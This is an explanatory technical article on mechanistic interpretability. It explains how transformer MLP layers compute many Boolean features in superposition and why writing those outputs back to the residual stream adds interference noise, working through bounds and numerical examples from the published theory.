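# The Cost of Writing Circuit Outputs Back to the Residual Stream Under Superposition

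## How a transformer layer reads from and writes to the residual stream

Large language models are transformers, neural networks that turn each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. All the layers share one vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, where later layers can use it. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have shown that a small number of neurons can compute the answers to an enormous number of yes-or-no questions about the input, provided that only a few of the relevant properties are present at once. Adding all those answers back to the stream is much harder, because they interfere with one another there, and the resulting noise limits how many the network can keep.

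The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it runs. Researchers in this field want to know how many separate computations one layer could be carrying out, which depends heavily on this noise. Most results are theorems and estimates about hand-designed networks, and many hold only as the networks grow very large. There is less evidence from trained language models.

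### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of the residual stream. The stream is the sum of a token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream itself does no processing. Each layer begins by reading from it through a linear map and ends by writing back to it through another. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it. The stream's width, D, ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

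A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes GPT-style models in which MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters. The theory of writing outputs back to the residual stream is mostly about MLP layers.

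### An MLP layer in three steps

Write x for the stream at one token position, a list of D numbers. An MLP layer with M neurons does the following.

1. It multiplies x by the input weights W_in, a matrix with M rows and D columns, and adds a constant b to each result. Every neuron now has one number: the dot product of x with that neuron's row, plus its constant.
2. It applies a nonlinearity to each number separately. The theory nearly always uses the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The M results are the neurons' activations, a.
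3. It multiplies a by the output weights W_out, a matrix with D rows and M columns, and adds the product to the stream.

In one line:

x′ = x + W_out · ReLU(W_in · x + b)

So each neuron has a row of W_in, which sets the direction it responds to, and a column of W_out, which sets the direction it writes to the stream. Real models also rescale x before the first step, and many use a smoother function than the ReLU, but the theory usually leaves both out.

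M is typically about four times D. With a stream of 1,000 dimensions, there are 4,000 neurons, and each of the two matrices has four million entries. The third step reduces 4,000 numbers to 1,000 in every layer. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has 100 times as many neurons before it as it has dimensions, and the same number after it. They expected space in the stream to be in high demand. They also saw hints that some neurons do little except free up space, since their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which would erase what they read.

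### Features, sparsity and superposition

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". Researchers have no agreed definition. Gurnee and colleagues settle for an interpretable property that most humans would recognise, while Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as any function that assigns a number to each text, whether or not a model computes it. Theorists often restrict the number to 0 for absent or 1 for present.

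The working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the stream. If the m features have values f₁, …, fₘ and directions φ₁, …, φₘ, all of length 1, then

x = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + fₘφₘ

This is the linear representation hypothesis. Much evidence supports it, though *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists exceptions: some quantities in language models vary along curves, and some concepts take up several dimensions.

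Most features are absent from most texts. Theorists call this sparsity, meaning that at most s of the m features are active (nonzero) on any one input, where s is far smaller than m.

A space of D dimensions has room for only D mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more features than that has to let some of the directions overlap, and this is superposition. The price is interference. To get the value of feature i, take the dot product of the stream with a readout vector, in the simplest case φᵢ itself:

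φᵢ · x = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ), summing over all j other than i

The first term is the value wanted. The sum is the interference, and only active features contribute to it.

### How large the interference is

If the directions are random, we can rotate the coordinate axes so that φᵢ lies along the first one without changing the problem. The overlap φᵢ · φⱼ is then the first coordinate of φⱼ. The squares of the D coordinates of φⱼ add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/D on average. A typical overlap therefore has magnitude about 1/√D and is as likely to be negative as positive.

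Now let s features be active, each with the value 1. The interference is a sum of s such overlaps with random signs. They partly cancel, so the sum grows only as √s, and its typical size is

√s × 1/√D = √(s/D)

With D = 1,000 and s = 10, a single overlap is about 0.03 and the total disturbance is about 0.1. An absent feature then reads as about 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 0, and a present one as about 0.9 or 1.1 instead of 1, so the two are easy to tell apart.

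That 0.1 is the typical error, though, and there are m readouts to get right. With 10,000 stored features, about 27 of the readouts will be off by more than 0.3 on an average input, and the worst by about 0.4. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a bound that takes this into account. For random directions and a fixed set of s active features, a width of

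D ≥ (2s/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

keeps all m interference errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Take s = 10, ε = 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%. Then 10,000 features need about 1,160 dimensions, and a million need about 1,530: a hundred times the features for a third more width. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials at each of many settings. The measured failure rates came close to those of a bell-curve approximation as failures became rare. How far language models rely on this kind of readout he leaves open.

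Training can also produce overlaps of this size, at least in toy networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in small trained models, the mean squared overlap between strongly represented features matched the theoretical bound well, and typical overlaps shrank as one over the square root of the width. Anthropic researchers observed interference directly in a tiny transformer. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they trained a one-layer model with a 256-dimensional stream and multiplied out its weights to see how strongly each input token promotes each possible next token. On the direct path through the stream, "IN" promotes "utions" more than any other token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this link can only make predictions worse. The researchers see no reason for it to be large except that thousands of such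 links have to share 256 dimensions.

### How many features a stream can store

Vompa's bound covers a typical input, while Garg and colleagues require the readouts to work for every combination of s active features. In the worst case, the overlaps can all have the same sign and add up to s/√D or more instead of canceling. That sum is already at least 0.3 in the example above. Random directions still suffice, but they need a width of order s² log m instead of s log m. Garg and colleagues prove that nearly this much width is also necessary for any choice of directions and readout vectors.

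In both cases the number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed s and a fixed tolerance, a stream can store a number of features exponential in its width, provided the network computes nothing with them. This has been proved for idealised features and exact arithmetic.

A more sophisticated decoder could work with a smaller width than a dot product needs. Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, needs a width of only about s log(m/s) to recover every combination exactly. But its decoders solve an optimisation problem for each input, whereas a neuron computes a dot product, adds a bias and applies an activation function. Garg and colleagues show that the bias and activation function do not help much in the worst case.

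Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea that networks store features this way its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks only to store and recover features. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then tries to recover x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Given five features and two dimensions, it keeps only the two most important features if all five are usually active. If they are rarely active, it can keep all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never keeps all five. Shi and colleagues show why the ReLU matters with the simplest case, in which two features are stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, with no error unless both are active, which is rare for sparse features. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize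 to real networks".

The toy model is mainly about storage. The work includes a small experiment in which a network computes absolute values in superposition, but *Circuits in superposition*, a post from Apollo Research, points out that the model doesn't explain how to compute with compressed features without unpacking them first.

### Readable features and written features

Such an account needs a precise sense of "the network has the value of this feature". Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, supply the one that most of the later theory uses. Let a(x) be some activation vector of the network on input x. Features f₁, …, fₘ are ε-linearly represented in it if every feature k has a readout vector rₖ such that

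|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε for every allowed input x

(The readout may include a constant term.) For features that are 0 or 1, the readout is then always above 1 − ε when the feature is present and below ε when it is absent.

A more common definition requires only that the readout be higher on every input with the feature than on every input without it. Hänni and colleagues reject this definition because the gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small. They prove that two features can both meet it while no MLP layer can compute "both are present" in a form that meets it. Features that are readable to within a small ε don't have this problem, and the next layer can compute with them.

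Saying that a layer has computed a new feature can mean two things. *Toward a mathematical framework for computation*, the research notes that grew into that paper, already separates them. The first is that some readout vector recovers the feature's value from the activations. The second is that the activation vector is close to a sum of nearly perpendicular feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. In a transformer, the second meaning applies most naturally to the residual stream, where it means that the layer has added the computed value along the feature's own write direction, so the next layer can read it.

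Being readable from the neurons is a weak requirement. The readout vector, a list of M numbers, only has to exist; the network doesn't have to apply it. A million readout vectors can exist without interfering with one another, and according to the notes, no real network needs a layer that holds all the readouts at once. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights leaves the AND of every pair of sparse input features readable in this sense. Finding such a feature with a probe is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

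Being written is another matter, because the next layer never sees the neurons. It sees the D numbers of the stream. If a neuron in the next layer has input weights w, its share of the previous layer's output is

w · (W_out a) = (W_outᵀ w) · a

Reading the residual stream with a vector w in effect applies the readout vector W_outᵀ w to the earlier neurons. These readout vectors lie in a space of at most D dimensions, while the neurons' activations have M dimensions. The same W_out has to read out all m′ computed features at once and add every result to the same D numbers, including the results for absent features, which should contribute exactly zero.

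The neurons can hold far more answers than there are neurons, and the stream can store exponentially many features, so neither looks like a bottleneck by itself. This leaves open why writing a feature back takes so many more resources than making it readable.

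## How a few neurons can compute many features at once

Hänni and colleagues introduced the standard example of a layer computing more features than it has neurons, the Universal AND task. The input is a list of m yes/no features, of which at most s are present. The output is the AND of every pair of features. If one feature is "this text is in French" and another is "this sentence mentions a dog", their AND is present only when a French text mentions a dog. A layer with M neurons solves the task if every AND can be read from those neurons to within ε on every allowed input. The aim is to use as few neurons as possible.

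ANDs are a natural choice because any yes/no function of a few inputs is a weighted sum of those inputs and their ANDs. For example, the XOR of f₁ and f₂, which is 1 when exactly one of them is present, equals f₁ + f₂ − 2·AND(f₁, f₂).

### The solution with one neuron per pair

A single neuron can compute the AND of two features exactly:

ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1)

A neuron can compute whether two binary features, x and y, are both present as ReLU(x + y − 1). The expression inside the ReLU is −1 when neither feature is present, 0 when one is and 1 when both are, so the neuron outputs 1 only when both are present. With this method, each pair needs its own neuron, so 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons. If only ten features are present, at most 45 of those neurons are active.

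We could also try to compute the AND of two features without any neurons. The linear readout (f₁ + f₂)/2 − 1/4 gives −1/4, 1/4 or 3/4 when zero, one or two features are present, so it is always off by 1/4. No linear readout has a smaller worst-case error. For any linear readout, the values for "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as the values for "only the first" and "only the second". For the true AND, those totals are 1 and 0. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one error is 1/4 or more.

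An error of 1/4 is too large when later layers combine several outputs. Suppose a later layer needs the sum of AND(1,2) and AND(3,4). Adding the two linear readouts gives (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄)/2 − 1/2. This equals 1/2 when only features 1 and 2 are present, where the correct sum is 1, and also when only features 1 and 3 are present, where the correct sum is 0. The circuit uses neurons to bring the error well below 1/4.

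A few thousand neurons can hold half a million answers because the answers are far from independent. They all follow from which features are present, and specifying which ten out of 1,000 are present takes only about 78 bits.

### Neurons that share the pairs

Hänni and colleagues choose the input weights at random. Each neuron is connected to each input with a small probability p. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. If k of a neuron's connected inputs are present, its activation is k − 1, or 0 if k is 0. So a neuron becomes active when any two of its connected inputs are present. A neuron connected to 20 inputs responds to 190 different pairs.

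To read the AND of a particular pair, take the average activation of all neurons that read both members. Suppose that four neurons read both feature 1 and feature 2:

| Neuron | Features it reads | 1 and 2 present | 1 and 3 present | 1, 2 and 3 present | 3 and 8 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1, 2, 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1, 2, 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
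| Average | | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Correct AND of 1 and 2 | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are present, neuron A activates, which on its own would wrongly indicate that features 1 and 2 are both present. The other three neurons are inactive, so the average is 0.25. If 40 neurons read features 1 and 2 and only one of them also read feature 3, the average would be 0.025. Neuron A's activation is correct for the pair of features 1 and 3, because the readout for that pair depends on it.

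### Why the error shrinks as the layer grows

The connection probability p has to be large enough for every pair to have neurons in common and small enough to keep false alarms rare.

On average, p²M neurons read both members of a pair. The chance that a given pair has no such neuron is about e^(−p²M), and there are about m²/2 pairs. *Computation in Superposition*, a short unsigned overview of the mathematics, concludes that p must exceed about √(2 ln m / M) for every pair to be readable.

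If feature 1 is present, feature 2 is absent, and s − 1 other features are present, each neuron in the readout has an activation equal to the number of those other features it reads, which is p(s − 1) on average. The correct answer is 0, so this is the typical error. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the average activation is 1 + p(s − 2). If neither is present, the average is only about (ps)²/2, because a neuron then activates only if it reads at least two of the other features present.

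The error is therefore roughly ps at worst. Since p cannot be much smaller than 1/√M, the error falls as 1/√M, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof by Hänni and colleagues uses a more generous p, log²(m)/√M, which gives each pair about log⁴(m) neurons. The chance that a random count strays far from its average falls exponentially with the size of the count. Counts this large are enough to cover all the pairs, and all of the roughly mˢ possible inputs, at the same time. For a fixed s, the proof bounds the error by a constant times log⁴(m)/√M. A target error of ε then requires a width of about

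M = log⁸(m)/ε²

So the width is polylogarithmic in m, meaning it grows only as a power of log m, while the number of ANDs grows as m². The proof, which holds for large enough m, shows that almost every random choice of connections works, so at least one suitable network exists.

The theorem establishes only how the required width grows. It leaves the constant open, so the number of neurons actually needed could be very different from what the formula gives. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs, with logarithms to base 2, log⁸(m) is about 25 billion. At ε = 0.1 the formula then gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron for each of the 500 billion pairs of inputs.

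The two conditions on p give a more useful estimate. If p(s − 1) is at most ε and p²M is at least 2 ln m, then

M ≥ 2 ln(m) · (s − 1)²/ε²

With a million inputs, ten of them present, and ε = 0.1, computing all 500 billion pairwise ANDs would take about 224,000 neurons. This estimate covers only the average error, and the error will be larger for a pair that happens to share few neurons.

A small layer cannot achieve even this. *Computation in Superposition* takes rough figures from a small language model that Anthropic studied: 500 neurons and 4,000 features, of which 10 to 20 are present at once. At this size, p would have to exceed 0.18 for every pair to share a neuron, but be well below 0.1 to keep false alarms rare. At p = 0.03, only 36% of the pairs share a neuron, and with ten features present, the average false alarm would still be 0.27, worse than the linear readout that uses no neurons.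 Other weights may do better at such sizes. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the task and found that they learn a different circuit, in which every neuron contributes to every output.

### ANDs of three or more features

The same neurons can also hold the AND of three features. Write A₁₂ for the average over neurons that read features 1 and 2, and A₁₂₃ for the average over neurons that read all three. The readout is

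A₁₂ + A₁₃ + A₂₃ − A₁₂₃

Ignoring false alarms, this equals 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 when all three features are present, and 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0 when only features 1 and 2 are. The connections have to be denser because every three features must now share neurons.

Hänni and colleagues use separate neurons for larger ANDs. For the AND of n features, they set the bias to −(n − 1), so that a neuron outputs zero unless at least n of its inputs are present. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates such as AND and OR, and they prove that one layer can make the outputs of a small circuit readable by combining ANDs of different sizes. The number of neurons required grows exponentially with the number of steps in the circuit, so longer computations need several layers.

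### Inputs that are already in superposition

So far, each feature has been a separate input. But an MLP layer in a transformer receives the D numbers of the residual stream, where the m features overlap. The construction still works if each neuron's input weights are the sum of the readout vectors of the features it should read. The dot product of those weights with the residual stream is then the sum of those features' values, plus interference.

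This interference limits how many features one neuron can read. Each reading is off by about √(s/D), and a neuron that reads pm features adds up pm such errors. If their signs are random, the total error is about √(pms/D). When this gets close to 1, neurons activate even when none of their features is present, so pm can be at most about D/s. But p must be at least about 1/√M, or some pairs of features will have no neuron in common. Together, these limits keep m below about D√M/s. If the layer has as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, the width has to grow as m^(2/3) rather than as a power of log m.

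Hänni and colleagues state a theorem for this case that improves on the estimate. Under their theorem, a width of about √m/ε², up to logarithms, is enough for all pairwise ANDs, given a suitable choice of feature directions. Their proof sketch uses the weights just described but leaves out the error calculation that leads to √m.

The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for the same task, but in its theorems that figure belongs to a result about deep networks, which carry out a circuit of many steps and correct the errors between steps. Shi and colleagues list the two results separately, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also connects the larger figure with the error-corrected circuits. The figures don't contradict each other, because both are widths that suffice. For a million features, they come to 1,000 and 10,000 neurons before logarithmic factors, which the theorems don't specify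 and which may be large.

Superposition in the residual stream causes little difficulty if neurons don't have to be shared. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give every pair of features its own neuron, which adds the readings of the two features and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Without interference the total would be 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 3/2. They prove that for random directions and random inputs, the stream needs a width of only 2 to 16 times s ln m when s is very small compared with m.

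The factor depends partly on the threshold. Raising it above 3/2 saves width because far more pairs have one present member than two, which leaves more chances for a false alarm than for a miss. The factor also depends on what counts as success. Making the expected number of wrong outputs vanish takes more width than making all outputs correct with high probability. A rare failure can involve many errors, because one very bad reading of a single feature spoils many pairs. For ten present features out of a million, the leading terms of the formulas give widths between about 1,400 and 2,600, but the 500 billion ANDs would then need 500 billion units.

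### Random weights and what a probe can show

The connections in the construction are random, but the weight 1, the bias −1 and the probability p are chosen by hand. Hänni and colleagues proved that ordinary random weights also leave every pairwise AND readable, so even these choices are unnecessary.

Four neurons are enough to see why. Give them all the combinations of weights +1 and −1 for features i and j, with no bias:

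| Weights for i and j | Only i present | Only j present | Both present | Sign in the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | + |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | − |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | − |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Signed sum | 0 | 0 | 2 | |

The readout adds the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. Half of the signed sum is exactly the AND.

In a large random layer, about a quarter of the neurons fall into each row of this table for any pair of features. The weights now vary in size, and other present features add random amounts, so the cancellation holds only on average. If feature j is absent, its weight doesn't affect the activations, and the readout adds as many neurons as it subtracts, so they cancel on average. If both features are present, two weights of the same sign push the sum further from zero, whether positive or negative. The ReLU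 keeps only the positive part, so neurons whose two weights share a sign have a higher average activation than the others, and the difference gives the AND.

For a fixed s, the remaining error is again about 1/√M up to logarithms, so the width needs to grow only polylogarithmically in m. Hänni and colleagues also prove a version for inputs in superposition, where m can be any fixed power of the width, provided all input vectors have about the same length. So for large enough m, a width far below √m is enough if the ANDs only have to be readable.

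The theorem makes a successful probe poor evidence that a network uses a feature. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations to detect a chosen feature, and a linear probe is a readout vector. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the theorem could explain why, as Marks observed in 2024, probes on language models can recover the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts. They urge the same caution about sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into features, because some of the features they find may play no part in what the model does next.

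The theorem does not imply that every probe for an AND will succeed. Deriving the theorem's readout vectors requires knowing the weights, and Shi and colleagues note that a probe trained on limited data is not guaranteed to find them. They write that showing a model uses a feature requires evidence from the model's later behaviour. Researchers could, for example, change the feature's value in the activations and check whether the output changes accordingly.

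### The readouts are never built

The full list of readout vectors, one for each pair of inputs, would be far larger than the layer itself. With 1,000 inputs and 5,000 neurons, the layer has five million input weights, while the list contains 499,500 × 5,000 numbers, or about 2.5 billion. No network has to apply the whole list. A network that did would need room for 499,500 outputs and would save nothing over using one neuron per pair. Newgas attaches such a readout layer to his toy networks, but treats it as a stand-in for a probe or for later layers that need many of the ANDs.

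Sharing neurons helps only if the rest of the network uses a small part of the list of ANDs. The rest of the network then has to select that part, and the weights have to encode the selection. The polylogarithmic width therefore does not conflict with the much higher lower bounds that Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* for networks that must be able to output any chosen list of ANDs.

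## Why writing the computed features back adds noise

When W_out adds the computed features to the residual stream, it also adds small errors from all the absent features. With enough features, these errors obscure the results. A short derivation shows how large the effect is for one layer. It is an illustration, not a published theorem, and it combines Hänni and colleagues' definitions with the way *Circuits in superposition* builds its output weights.

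### Reading one feature back from the stream

Suppose a layer computes m′ new features with values g₁, …, gₘ′, each 0 or 1. Feature k has a readout vector rₖ, which recovers its value from the neurons' activations a with a small error eₖ:

rₖ · a = gₖ + eₖ

It also has a write direction ψₖ, a random vector of length 1 in the stream. To write feature k, the layer has to compute the number rₖ · a and add that multiple of ψₖ to the stream. The matrix ψₖrₖᵀ does both. It has D rows and M columns, like W_out, so the layer can write all m′ features by using the sum of these matrices as its output weights:

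W_out = ψ₁r₁ᵀ + ψ₂r₂ᵀ + … + ψₘ′rₘ′ᵀ

A neuron in the next layer that needs feature i takes the dot product of the stream with ψᵢ. From this layer's output it gets

ψᵢ · (W_out a) = gᵢ + eᵢ + Σ gₖ(ψᵢ · ψₖ) + Σ eₖ(ψᵢ · ψₖ)

where both sums run over all k other than i. The result has four parts:

- **The correct value**, gᵢ.
- **The feature's own readout error**, eᵢ, which has size ε.
- **Storage interference**, Σ gₖ(ψᵢ · ψₖ). Only active outputs contribute. If s′ of them are active, it comes to about √(s′/D), as for any features that a stream stores.
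- **Write-back noise**, Σ eₖ(ψᵢ · ψₖ). All m′ outputs contribute, active or not. Each term has size about ε/√D, and if the signs are random, the total is about ε√(m′/D).

Whatever earlier layers have left in the stream adds more storage interference, which the formula leaves out.

### Why absent features add noise

An absent feature adds nothing to the residual stream when a network only stores features, because its value is 0. But when a layer computes features on shared neurons, the readout of an absent feature is only close to 0, so its output weights write noise to the stream. The layer cannot remove these small values before writing them, because W_out is linear and comes after the ReLU. Setting each one to exactly 0 would require a threshold, and therefore a neuron, for every output, which would lose the advantage of sharing neurons.

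The weights show the same thing. Reading the stream with ψᵢ in effect applies this readout vector to the earlier neurons:

W_outᵀψᵢ = rᵢ + Σ (ψᵢ · ψₖ) rₖ

The next layer gets the readout vector rᵢ it needs plus a small multiple of every other readout vector. These multiples depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every input. With D = 1,000 dimensions and m′ = 1,000,000 outputs, the unwanted part is about √(m′/D) ≈ 32 times as long as rᵢ. The reading is still usable only if nearly all the other readouts are very close to 0.

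### How small the readout errors can be

A layer with far fewer neurons than outputs cannot make its readout errors arbitrarily small. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves a lower bound on these errors that holds for every choice of readout vectors. To apply it to pairwise ANDs, we consider all the inputs with exactly two features present, each of which makes one AND true. We list the readout of every AND on every one of these inputs in an m′ × m′ table, which ideally has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

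But every entry is a dot product of two lists of M numbers, so the table, as a matrix, has rank at most M. For any such matrix, the square of the sum of the diagonal entries is at most M times the sum of all the squared entries. If the readouts are scaled so that the diagonal entries are all 1, the squared entries must therefore add up to at least m′²/M. The diagonal accounts for only m′ of this. The rest has to come from the m′(m′ − 1) entries that should be 0, so their mean square is at least

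(m′ − M) / (M(m′ − 1))

When there are many more outputs than neurons, this is close to 1/M, so a typical error is at least 1/√M. The constructions by Hänni and colleagues achieve this bound up to logarithmic factors, so ε ≈ 1/√M is about the best a layer can do with one active output. With s′ active outputs, their errors add up with random signs, and ε grows to about √(s′/M).

The same theorem applies to write directions, with D in place of M, so the bound is about 1/√D, and random directions nearly reach it. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* measured mean squared interference at most 0.05% above the minimum in seven random arrangements. A network would therefore gain almost nothing on average by spacing its write directions more carefully.

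### How many outputs fit

With ε = √(s′/M), the write-back noise is about

√(s′m′/(MD)) = √(s′/D) × √(m′/M)

The first factor is the storage interference. Write-back noise exceeds this interference once a layer writes more than about twice as many outputs as it has neurons. The noise stays small only if s′m′ is well below MD, the number of output weights.

For a stream with 1,000 dimensions and a layer with 4,000 neurons, MD is four million. With one active output, the typical sizes are:

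| Outputs written | Own readout error | Storage interference | Write-back noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 1 |

At four million outputs, the noise is as large as the signal. At 100,000 outputs, the noise is 0.16, which still causes errors. If it is normally distributed, about 100 absent features will read above 1/2 on a typical input, compared with none from storage interference alone. With ten active outputs instead of one, all the errors in the table are about three times as large, which raises the noise at 100,000 outputs to 0.5.

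*Circuits in superposition* derives the same expression, up to a logarithmic factor, for a layer that runs many small networks at once. If each small network has one neuron and one dimension, the paper's estimate of the interference reduces to √(s′m′/(MD)). Linda Linsefors got the same result for one layer, and found that this construction accumulates too much noise over several layers. Both calculations estimate typical noise, and neither proves that every design must have this much.

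### Writing everything without choosing

The noise can be avoided, because the derivation assumes that the write directions are unrelated to the readout vectors, and they don't have to be. Hänni and colleagues prove that in a layer with random weights, the readout vectors of all the pairwise ANDs are nearly perpendicular to one another. W_out could then compress the M activations into D dimensions at random. Random compression roughly preserves dot products, so every AND would stay readable from the stream, with an error not much larger than the storage interference.

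Such a layer writes out all the ANDs it computes, without selecting among them. The write direction of each AND follows from the weights of the neurons that compute it, so the network can't choose it to match a direction that a later layer already reads. It also can't combine a few chosen ANDs into one new feature while leaving out the rest. The next layer has to make the selection, and the noise returns once each of its neurons reads many features.

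### Why a second Universal AND layer fails

The Universal AND shows this in a network without a separate residual stream, where every layer has M neurons and passes its activations straight to the next. If the network starts with M features, each in its own dimension, one Universal AND layer computes about M²/2 new features from them, or 499,500 if M is 1,000.

Now let a second layer compute the AND of every pair of these. With a connection probability of about 1/√M, the lowest that lets every pair share a neuron (leaving out logarithmic factors), each neuron reads about 15,800 of the 499,500 features. Even if only one of the 499,500 is active, each reading is off by about 0.03. If the signs are random, the total error is

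√15,800 × 0.03 ≈ 4

A neuron should activate when its input exceeds 1, so noise of this size makes neurons activate at random.

With one feature active, a neuron can read only about D features before it misfires, which limits the total to about D√M. In the example, this limit is about 31,600, a sixteenth of what the first layer produces.

Here too, the noise comes mainly from absent features. Hänni and colleagues prove a bound on the noise for layers whose input weights have random signs. If each feature's reading is off by at most ε, the noise that enters a neuron is at most about ε times the square root of the number of features it reads, up to logarithmic factors. The bound counts every feature the neuron reads, including the absent ones.

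The number of active features also grows with each layer. Ten present features make 45 pairwise ANDs true, and those 45 make 990 ANDs of ANDs true. Storage interference grows with the square root of the number of active features, so the second layer would have more noise than the example allows for, and a third layer would have even more.

This limit is compatible with two results by Hänni and colleagues that seem to contradict it. Their theorem for inputs in superposition allows about M² inputs, up to logarithms, just enough for the second layer. But it assumes feature directions that suit the layer, and the directions of the first layer's ANDs can't be chosen freely. Even if they could, a third layer would have about M⁴/8 input features, which is too many. Their theorem about random weights has no such limit, but it only makes the ANDs readable and doesn't require any neuron to respond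 to particular features.

### Computing only a chosen list of ANDs

A network that must keep computing can instead compute only the ANDs it needs. In this task, which Hänni and colleagues call targeted superpositional AND, the network computes the AND of each pair of features on a given list. Their theorem covers lists with about as many pairs as there are features, so the number of features stays roughly the same from layer to layer.

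The construction works as follows.

1. For each pair on the list, pick a random set of about √(M/s) neurons.
2. Connect both features to every neuron in the set, giving each connection a random weight of +1 or −1. A feature that belongs to several pairs connects to the neurons of all of them.
3. Give every neuron a bias of −1. If both features of a pair are present, a neuron with weight +1 for both receives 2 and outputs 1. With any other combination of signs, it outputs 0. If only one of the features is present, the neuron receives at most 1 and also outputs 0.
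4. Read the AND by averaging the neurons in the set that have weight +1 for both features. These are about a quarter of the set.

With 4,000 neurons and ten active inputs, each pair gets about 20 neurons, of which about five count toward the readout.

In the Universal AND, a neuron has to read a fixed share of all the features. Here it reads only the features in the pairs it helps compute, so a shorter list of pairs means less noise. In the example, each pair uses 20 neurons and adds two connections to each. With 100,000 pairs spread over 4,000 neurons, each neuron reads about 1,000 features. In a 1,000-dimensional stream, that is enough to make neurons misfire, so the list would have to be much shorter.

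More neurons per pair average out false alarms better but use up this allowance sooner. In the research notes that became the paper, the number of neurons per pair grows only as a power of log m, which is far below √(M/s) in the limit of very wide layers. The researchers estimate that a layer can then compute about MD chosen ANDs, up to logarithmic factors, even if the stream stores far more features than that. MD is again the number of output weights, although here the noise comes from the input side.

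Some lists contain a feature, such as "this text is in English", that belongs to very many pairs. It would connect to so many neurons that its interference would be unmanageable. Hänni and colleagues therefore divide the list into parts and give each part its own neurons. Within a part, each feature that belongs to many pairs gets its own share of the neurons, and the neuron sets for its pairs come from that share. They state that every list can be divided into a small enough number of suitable parts but don't give the full argument.

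The readout error after this layer is about s/√M, up to logarithmic factors, where s is the number of active inputs and M is the number of neurons. It grows with s rather than √s because s active inputs can make about s²/2 of the chosen ANDs true. With 4,000 neurons and ten active inputs, the error is about 0.16 before the logarithmic factors. A network can't repeat this step many times unless something reduces the error between repetitions.

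### When the errors do not cancel

All these estimates assume that errors have random signs and partly cancel. Lucius Bushnaq, who later co-wrote *Circuits in superposition*, questioned this in a comment on the research notes. The overlaps between features are fixed once the weights have been randomly chosen, so a given combination of features produces the same errors every time.

He pointed out that some sets of features all have positive overlaps with one another. If a neuron reads many features from such a set, their errors add up instead of canceling. A thousand errors of size 1/√1,000 add up to about 1 if their signs are random, but if they all have the same sign, 32 of them reach that total. A neuron could then read only about √D features instead of D. Before logarithmic factors, a layer with 4,000 neurons and a 1,000-dimensional stream could compute about 126,000 chosen ANDs instead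 of four million.

Bushnaq initially worried, without a specific failure in mind, that errors from several layers might combine to make long computations impossible. They might do so because the write directions in later layers depend on what earlier layers have computed. He compared overlooking such errors to designing a perpetual motion machine by ignoring small energy losses that turn out to be connected.

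He then found a concrete case where the signs are not random. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the features that a ReLU layer computes all have positive overlaps in its activations. In the Universal AND, some neurons read both features of a given pair. If a second pair shares one feature with the first, a fraction p of these neurons also read both features of the second pair, where p is the connection probability. If the pairs share no feature, the fraction is p². With 4,000 neurons, p is at least about 0.016, so p² is at least about 0.00025. Both overlaps are positive, and the readout errors of this construction are never negative. We therefore can't assume random signs when a second ReLU layer reads these activations directly.

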